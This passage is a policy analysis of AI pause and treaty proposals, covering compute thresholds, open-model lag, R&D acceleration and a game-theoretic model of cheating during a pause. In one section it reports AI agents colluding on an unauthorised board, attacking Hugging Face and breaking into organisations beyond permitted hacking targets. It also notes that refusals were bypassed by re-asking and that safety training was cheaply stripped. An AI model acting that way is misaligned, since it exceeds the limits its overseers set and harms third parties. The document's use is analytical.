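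Sabotage can keep working for longer as the compute requirement falls. A state that wants dominance has to beat its rivals, not just reach a fixed level of capability, so it will want as much compute as possible for as long as compute decides who leads. Its largest data centres would remain the best targets. But sabotage would stop working if a project small enough to hide could produce a system powerful enough to end the contest. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years, and MIRI's team are already unsure whether investigators could find a site of that size.

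If the cost of a given ability falls quickly, the case for building defences is stronger, but defenders have less time. A group with \$100,000 would wait 6.3 years for an ability that now costs \$100 million if the cost fell threefold each year, but only 1.7 years if it fell sixtyfold.

In the worked example, data centres remain the right place to inspect for most of a decade at the threefold rate and for about two years at the sixtyfold rate. After that, inspectors would eventually need to monitor home computers, a measure that Barnett and colleagues list as having no working prototype.

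### Hidden chips, scattered training and inference

A policy that missed too many chips would fail even if the compute requirement fell slowly. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records. Governments that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips, and may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. In the worked example, a thousand hidden H100s running for a year could train the dangerous system after about three years of progress if the requirement falls threefold each year, or after about two years if it falls sixfold.

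A developer might also spread one training run over many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s, each lawful without monitoring, would total 1,008 chips. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled developer might disguise the traffic. They could also lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to inspect many more people.

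Extra compute at inference also raises capability. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that, on some tests, the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. One such jump would use up about two years of the margin at the threefold rate. If dangerous abilities require a great deal of inference, they may appear only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. But a few chips can run a model that is dangerous in ordinary use. The weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy.

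### What measurement would settle the dispute

In September 2025, a DeepSeek model trained with $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP scored 65.9 on a widely used index of AI ability. Scher predicted that a year later some model would score 65 with about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a twentieth as much. His critic predicted about $3 \times 10^{23}$, roughly a thirteenth as much, so they disagreed less than their argument suggested about how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A fair check of these predictions has to use the same version of the index as Scher, and it would provide little evidence about progress beyond the frontier.

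Governments considering a limit need to know how capable a model of a given size can become, and how quickly that changes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores that the best models reach at each level of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. It also shows that testers can recover nearly the same results with about a fifth of the evaluation effort, so an inspection body could repeat the exercise often.

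Published models don't show how much progress comes from better methods and how much from distillation, so this would also take an experiment. Each year, researchers could train models at $10^{22}$, $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP with the best methods available, once with help from stronger models and once without. They would test the models on dangerous abilities, such as carrying out AI research, instead of on general exams. If the models trained without help improved only slowly, limits on compute could last for many years. If they improved tenfold a year or more, no limit would last without controls on research. Ho also suggests studying how a shortage of compute affects progress, which would test whether a treaty would slow the search for better methods.

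These experiments could settle how fast the compute requirement is falling, but not how much compute a superintelligence needs, because nobody can measure that without building one.

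## How many actors could build one, and whose intentions matter

As a dangerous system becomes cheaper to train, more people can build one, and a plan has to restrain more of them. The proposals differ widely on how many actors they need to restrain. Plan A and MAIM mostly concern two governments, and MIRI's treaty relies on the same two to bring in or suppress everyone else. Amodei would start with a few companies in democratic countries. Buterin, Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous abilities to reach nearly anyone eventually.

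The number of actors who could build advanced AI matters more for some dangers than for others. A plan to prevent accidents has to stop careful developers as well as reckless ones, while a plan to prevent terrorism can leave a careful company alone as long as nobody steals or copies its models.

### How far behind the followers are

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates about six months for a pause by the United States alone and a couple of years for a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere. MIRI bases these estimates on data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares the best models from each country.

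Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, supports the six-month figure. Since 2023 every model to lead the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, so if the United States alone paused, the time before Chinese models caught up would depend a good deal on when the pause began.

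Most other measurements concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of these measurements. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also made its own.

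| Measured by | What trails the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Open models that run on a home graphics card | A year or less |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models, general ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
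| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leaders, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability that the model solves the task is

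$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

The evaluators estimated the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty by fitting both to the results, then looked for the American model closest in ability to V4 Pro. They used 35 models and 16 sets of tests chosen in advance, including some that developers could not have seen. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known public science exam, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can train models towards public tests, so CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to how far behind V4 Pro was.

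AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing, but Epoch's October figure doesn't continue that trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which leaders pull ahead with a new method and followers then learn to copy it.

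A lag of this kind measures how long followers took to reach a level that leaders had already passed, so it can't include a level that no follower has reached yet. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open models will match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The next strong open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was still well short of the leaders in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit a browser component, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, but the best models did so in about 20.

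### Following is easier than leading

A developer that stays six months behind the frontier would not necessarily reach superintelligence six months after the leaders stopped. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho describes three ways a developer with less compute can compete: copying the leaders' methods, training on their models' outputs, or inventing better methods of its own. The first two mainly help it catch up, and only invention gives it a chance of getting ahead.

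Catching up can take far fewer resources than leading. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. K2.5 took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, roughly an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Part of the saving comes from knowing that something is possible. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little about either was public.

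Another part may come from distillation, which can pass many of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skills to a smaller model with about four billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected a hundred billion tokens that way. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

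None of this helps a developer that has already caught up. To go further, it would have to do its own research, which takes a lot of compute. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did, and most of their compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the leaders would take two years to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, a follower working half as fast would take four years from the same point. MIRI's team acknowledge that nobody knows how far superintelligence is from the current frontier, so their six-month figure covers only the time until China reaches America's present level.

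Ho doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute can fully make up the difference, but he is asking whether they could overtake leaders who keep advancing. During a pause the leaders stop advancing, so even a slow follower eventually passes them. Followers might also speed up. Researchers at the paused companies would want other jobs, and chips that those companies no longer bought would go to other customers unless export controls stopped the sales. If the best available models could do AI research, followers could use them to replace some of the staff they lacked. A lone American pause is still likely to provide more time than the lag suggests, but anyone relying on the extra time would have to stop chips and staff from leaving.

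### Two governments, a few companies or anyone

The evidence supports the proposals that focus on the American and Chinese governments, provided that the danger is a system more capable than today's best. Four Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, made the strongest open models in Epoch's data for spring 2026, and American companies made the strongest closed ones. The two governments could regulate all of these companies without any other country's agreement.

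It is less clear why so few developers are near the frontier. The training runs behind the best Chinese open models of late 2025 used four to six times MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. At the team's estimate of a million dollars for a run at the limit, each would have cost a few million, which thousands of organisations could afford. The experiments before the final run cost far more and require staff who know what to try. These barriers would weaken if the companies published their methods in full or if AI systems learned to run the experiments. MIRI's estimate of a couple of years for the next country after China therefore deserves less confidence than its estimate for China. Developers elsewhere can build on open Chinese models, and comparing countries' current models doesn't show how quickly a government could do this if it had a reason to hurry.

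If the danger is misuse of a system that already exists, the relevant number is how many people can run it. In *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), technology executive Knaan Harpaz argues that all the leading companies' safety work gives only temporary protection, because an open model soon matches the abilities of even a well-protected one, and users can remove its safety training. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in under an hour, for less than \$2.50. Harpaz concludes that governments should stop the production of AI chips for data centres, because they can't recall software and chips are the only physical bottleneck.

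His conclusion doesn't follow from the open-weight lag. Followers have been matching earlier frontier models with a fraction of the leaders' compute, and they could continue to do so with existing chips. A halt on chip production would slow the leaders first. Knaan Harpaz concedes that existing chips might be enough for a dangerous training run, but he calls small-scale cheating irrelevant because frontier training requires more than 50,000 chips. That claim is reasonable only if the threat is a system beyond the current frontier.

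The open-weight lag also depends on whether a few companies choose to publish. Ho notes that Meta and Alibaba have moved towards keeping their best models closed, while Baidu moved towards publishing after DeepSeek's success. If four or five companies stopped publishing weights, new abilities could take years rather than months to reach everyone, unless somebody stole the weights or another developer started publishing instead. Proposals that assume anyone will eventually have a dangerous model are right about the long run, because training keeps getting cheaper, but governments have some influence over how soon that happens.

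### Whom each proposal fears

| Feared actor | Proposals that rest mainly on this fear | Whom they can exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer, however well-meaning | MIRI's treaty, Miotti's ban | Nobody, until alignment is solved |
| A rival state | MAIM, tighter controls on chips for China | Allies, and projects that make no bid for dominance |
| Terrorists and criminals | Nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Toner's adaptation buffers | Licensed developers and vetted users |
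| Whoever controls the winning system | d/acc, the voting rules in MacAskill's coalition | Several developers who can restrain one another |

Some proposals combine these fears. Amodei worries about both misaligned models and the Chinese government. A policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 from his company, Anthropic, concentrates on the latter. It recommends tighter limits on Chinese companies' access to compute and an effort to disrupt distillation, so that democracies can establish a commanding lead. MAIM can rest on fear of a rival, of losing control, or both. MAGIC exempts only itself, which makes sense only if one institute could succeed where others would fail.

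If the danger comes from malice or ambition, a developer trusted to have neither can safely be exempted from restrictions. Good intentions are not enough to prevent misalignment. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of building a superintelligence and losing control of it. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is $1 - 0.9^5$, about 41%. Allowing only one of them to continue reduces the chance to 10%, which MIRI's team still considers far too high.

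The chances of disaster may not be independent, because all five developers would be using similar methods on the same unsolved problem. In the extreme case, either every attempt fails or none does, so one careful developer is as dangerous as five and only stopping all of them reduces the risk. That is why MIRI's treaty has to cover every country and can't license anyone. The argument no longer holds if care makes a large difference, for instance if a patient developer had a 0.1% chance of disaster and a hurried one 10%. Governments would then have good reason to license the patient developer and stop the others, as Plan A and MacAskill's coalition would in different ways.

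### Accidents by developers who meant well

Several accidents in 2026 showed how little a developer's intentions can matter. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the program that scored their test worked. Anthropic, whose public position has been among the most cautious, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests.

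These incidents are good evidence that a company can mean well, watch its systems and still fail to keep them within the limits it set. They are also a reason not to exempt a developer because of its reputation for caution. But they are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would turn on humanity. People had told the agents to break into something as part of hacking tests, and the agents went beyond the permitted targets. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents had a lasting goal of their own. The victims also recovered. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

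Developers have also judged the risk themselves. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report of October 2025 rated the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as very low but not completely negligible. A month earlier, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at up to 25%, according to MIRI's paper. The two judgements are compatible, since the report covered a single existing model, while Amodei was talking about the future of AI and dangers of every kind. MIRI's team could accept both, since they fear a much more capable system.

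Ratings of current models therefore can't settle whether future ones need a universal ban. A company that rates its own product has an interest in a low figure, and its head's prediction about future models is still a guess. It would be more informative to track how often agents given comparable freedom exceed their limits as they become more capable. If they did so less often, ordinary engineering and licensing would look more promising. If they did so more often, or became better at concealing it, the case for exempting nobody would be stronger. To measure this, companies would have to report failures per test as well as the failures that reach the news, and outsiders would have to check the count.

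When there are many developers, even those who fear AI may keep building it. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation, but he has indicated that he builds it because others would do so without him. A developer in his position achieves little by stopping alone. The more developers there are, the more of them can reason this way, so a voluntary pause needs either very few participants or a way to restrain those who refuse.

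### Criminals and terrorists

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps amateurs do dangerous biology is a randomised trial with models from mid-2025. Researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, or four people and five people if the groups were about equal in size.

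The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about smaller effects, because so few people succeeded in either group. A rough calculation gives a 95% range for the difference in success rates from nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate. It also didn't test trained biologists, who would start from a much higher level. Models have improved a great deal since, and no comparable trial has tested the newer ones. A government that based its policy on this result would have to assume that the next few generations of models would be no more helpful in a laboratory.

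The evidence on hacking, which needs no laboratory, is more worrying. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly \$1,000 per release. A criminal group could afford that, although experienced researchers ran the test and an amateur might not manage it. Kimi K3, though it trails the leading models, completed the whole simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. That network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small and badly protected organisations.

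Safeguards did little to stop either government's testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Once the weights are public, the developer also can't monitor or ban users. A plan aimed at criminals can therefore let developers train powerful models, but it has to control what they publish.

### What trusted exceptions require

Even if a developer is trusted enough to be exempted, its models can be stolen. Knaan Harpaz cites a RAND analysis which concluded that no leading AI company was close to the level of security needed against the most capable states. If that is still true, a government that exempts its own companies because it fears a rival may end up supplying that rival with their models. Theft would also let followers catch up with the leaders immediately, so the seven-month Chinese lag and the open-weight lag would be poor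 guides to how long a lead could last.

Distillation makes a similar leak possible without a break-in. Ho points out that leading companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, which would leave followers with weaker models to distill from. That would help against rival states and criminals, but it would add to the concentration of power that Buterin fears.

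The risk of exempting a developer also depends on what it might build, because the model could be stolen. A stolen model at today's level would mostly help criminals and rival companies, but one that could do AI research would create another developer for a treaty to restrain, possibly in a country that had never trained a frontier model of its own.

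## How fast progress would be, and how much time there is to respond

If a thief stole a model that could do AI research, other governments would have some time to act before the thief gained a decisive advantage. They would also have some time if a country broke a treaty. How much depends on how fast AI progresses, which probably divides the proposals more than any other question. Each approach needs something different from the pace of progress:

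- MIRI's halt has to take effect before anyone has a system that can carry out AI research by itself.
- A pause of limited length works only while a cheat needs longer to gain an advantage than the others need to notice and respond.
- Sabotage needs progress fast enough to make a small lead decisive, but slow enough for rivals to see the project and strike.
- Defence needs months or years between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread.

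### The length of task AI can finish

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's January 2026 figures put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and about three and a half hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR extended its tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a work week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

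If that rate continued, AI would reach tasks that take a work year in about 20 months. At the older estimate of one doubling every seven months, it would take more than three years.

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress there may be faster than in work that needs judgement, such as choosing a research direction. METR added some open-ended tasks to test this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the three measures on which it found faster progress are mostly about programming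 and mathematics.

The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's systems finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular forecasts imply. This evidence is important because it concerns the work that would have to speed up for AI to improve itself. But it covers only a few months and includes little from Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

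Naam's objection matters less for defence. A hacking attempt either works or fails, so developers can train models on hacking as they do on programming. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. Defenders could therefore have very little time to respond, even if AI remained poor at directing research for years.

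### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26% is a share of researchers' working time, and Claude did that part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the research as a whole would go at most $1/0.74$, or 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead.

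METR looked for such an effect inside Anthropic from August to October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

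The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

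Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers little weight. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

There is fairly good evidence that research at one company has become faster, but the evidence for how much faster is weak. Even a doubling in speed would matter for the proposals, because if an inspection body took a year to act, as much progress would happen in that time as used to happen in two years.

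### Whether the acceleration continues

Progress that has doubled in speed may or may not keep accelerating. Better AI makes research faster, but further discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months. If each later generation takes 30% less time than the one before, four generations take about 30 months, instead of 48 at a constant pace, and all the later ones would fit into the following ten months. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, four generations take about 64 months.

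It is hard to tell these cases apart from one year of faster progress, especially as METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. METR saw no major bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. People who expect progress to slow down soon still have to identify a bottleneck. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the case for an explosion relies on evidence the public can't see.

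Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated vary by several years. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures to near-full automation of its research by about the end of 2027. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and that a simple METR model projects 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. Forecasts also differ on how quickly AI would improve after that. The AI Futures Project has published estimates of the time from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its medians range from 9 to 18 months, and its 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

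Extrapolation is a poor guide on its own, but recent surprises have mostly been that progress was faster than expected. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If Todd is right, a treaty that takes a year or two to come into force would come too late or only just in time, even if governments began now. Governments have several years to prepare if METR's simple model is right.

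### Whether anyone would notice in time

In its August assessment, IFP tries to avoid relying on either forecast. The assessment responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP found real support for the claim that companies are moving towards automation, but much less for claims about how much automation would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. Epoch AI's independent tests at the time showed no recent speed-up.

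It therefore proposes an "if-then" rule. Officials would agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company could carry on until it crossed one, and officials would then encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work, defences or useful products. To know when a company had crossed a threshold, governments would need figures that companies mostly keep private, such as how often people review AI's work and how much better the internal models are than the public ones.

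This is less disruptive than halting now, and it does little harm if automation falls short of expectations. It works only if someone can recognise the threshold and act before progress has gone far beyond it, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 is not encouraging. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

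METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, and could do so only because Anthropic had given it access. If progress were twice as fast as before, that delay would cover more than seven months of progress at the old rate.

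Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says many of METR's conclusions match his own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders may have to judge the threshold without the best evidence, unless governments get private access.

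International thresholds would be harder still. IFP thinks the United States could enforce domestic limits through the law today, but that a reliable international agreement would currently need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. Tools that could check how a rival uses its chips without revealing the rival's secrets are immature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

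### How a pause loses its response window

Even with good inspectors, a pause may become harder to maintain each month. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI when the leader's best system can automate machine learning engineering. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips.

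Gan measures capability from 0, where the leader stops, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower secretly resumes work, its capability $F_B$ rises towards the leader's frozen level $F$ at the rate

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a\,e^{\gamma t}\,10^{F_B} + \delta\,(F-F_B).$$

The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as it adds chips and its models improve. The second is what it learns from the leader's existing work, equal to 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. In the example, compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so $e^{\gamma t}$ doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause therefore begins with its own research running at four times the pace it would have had on the first day. Learning from the leader gets no faster, so the time to catch up falls only by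 about half, from 12 months to 5.74.

The response window $w$ is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, a restart takes no time.

Next, Gan asks whether either country would cheat. He gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it gets away with cheating. Monitoring produces evidence of cheating at an average rate of $m$ findings a month, so it misses a cheat throughout the window with probability $e^{-mw}$. A country that is caught ends up in a race. It has no reason to cheat if

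$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}),$$

which simplifies to

$$mw \ge \ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0} = 0.383.$$

Gan calls 0.383 the temptation to break out. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to overcome the temptation.

But monitoring costs each country $27m$, and cooperation is worth only $2.5 - 1.0 = 1.5$ more than a race. Neither will pay for more than $1.5/27 = 0.0556$ findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. Dividing the temptation by this maximum gives the shortest window in which cooperation can work:

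$$w_{\min} = \frac{0.383}{0.0556} \approx 6.89 \text{ months}.$$

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh what the countries gain from cooperating. The countries' visible capabilities have not changed, so a government that watched only the gap between the best models would miss the problem.

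Deterrence in this sense is also rather weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. It holds back because cheating is no better on average than keeping the agreement. A government that feared extinction would probably want cheating to succeed less often. To cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10% on the first day, monitoring would have to produce 0.192 findings a month, more than three times what the countries would pay for.

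### How much depends on the inputs

The date of 18.9 months moves a great deal when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
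| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

Safety research makes an agreement easier to reach because it makes cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable. Equal compute makes an agreement harder to reach because the follower can then catch up on its own in 4.4 months. Halving the monitoring cost would make an agreement possible between rivals with equal compute, since the shortest workable window would fall to 3.45 months.

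Gan presents all of this as an illustration. He chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself, with no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time, the 18-month takeoff and its 75% risk of catastrophe come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. A comparison with Plan A therefore tests whether the plan fits the project's own assumptions about the threat, and provides little evidence about whether those assumptions are right.

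The payoffs also assume milder risks than the scenario does. The agreement is shorter when the estimated risk is either very high or fairly low. When Gan uses the scenario's figures, under which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. In a version with a much lower risk, cooperation is worth so little that it fails almost at once.

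How much safety a pause provides also depends on whether the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from the other. Gan finds that if it does, a 24-month joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country carries on, the pause cuts it only from 99% to 79%.

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, about three times as long as cooperation holds in the main example. Cheaper monitoring would not by itself make cooperation last that long. Gan's analysis stops at 31.8 months because by then his 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. In a longer pause with monitoring at half the cost, the window would become too short after roughly three years.

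This result is less damaging to Plan A than it seems, because the cheating country in Gan's scenario can use its whole growing research programme. Under Plan A, the two governments jointly control new chips, so a cheating country would have only the 1.5% or so of chips that investigators missed. The result is more worrying for a pause that limits training but lets each country keep adding chips. Buterin's soft pause would last only a year or two and switch off most chips, so it would face this problem much less.

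### Why the starting level matters

The nuclear deal with Iran tried to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Governments could design an AI pause in the same way, setting the permitted level of capability according to how long a violator would take to reach a dangerous one. The permitted level may be well below the dangerous one, because an AI that is halfway to doing research by itself can help with the rest of its development, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make the other half easier to enrich. If a pause begins at a higher level of capability, a violator would need less time to reach the dangerous level.

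In Gan's formula for the leader's progress, this effect makes research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom, with the same compute. The table gives the time from each starting level to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The middle column is for a full-speed national programme that keeps adding chips. The last column is for a secret programme that has 1.5% of the national programme's research compute when the pause begins and never gets more. These figures are calculated from his formula and don't appear in his paper.

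| Level at which the pause begins | Full programme | Hidden 1.5%, no new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Automated machine learning engineering | 18 months | 21.5 years |
| A quarter of the way up | 7 months | 5.9 years |
| Halfway | 2.9 months | 2.2 years |
| Three-quarters of the way | 1 month | 8 months |

Plan A estimates that a secret project on hidden chips would need more than a decade. Under this formula, that holds only if the pause begins near the bottom of the scale. Plan A pauses near the top, at the level of the best human experts, so its estimate requires the next step, to superintelligence, to be much harder for a small project than the formula would suggest if extended to that step. It might be that hard, as the formula does not cover that step and the scale itself is an assumption. If the hidden stock of chips could also double every six months, the 21.5 years in the first row would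 shrink to four.

A government that takes this argument seriously should prefer to pause early, and might want companies to delete models that are too close to the dangerous level. Deletion would be expensive, and it would achieve little once anyone could download a model of similar ability. A lower limit on chips could provide some of the same extra time without deleting any models. But an early pause would come before researchers could study the systems they most need to understand, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

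### Observations that would change the estimates

METR could repeat its investigation at Anthropic and extend it to other companies. If several generations of better models arrived during 2027 and the acceleration stayed near two, a runaway would look less likely, and thresholds of the kind IFP proposes would be more practical. If the acceleration rose to three or four, or if the figure for all developers rose from 1.4 towards Anthropic's, governments would have good reason to agree on limits before any clearer warning.

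If Naam is right, OpenAI's internal task lengths should keep growing slowly at 80% reliability, and METR's staff should keep rejecting the evaluations that AI designs. If both results changed, the main evidence that judgement holds back automated research would be gone.

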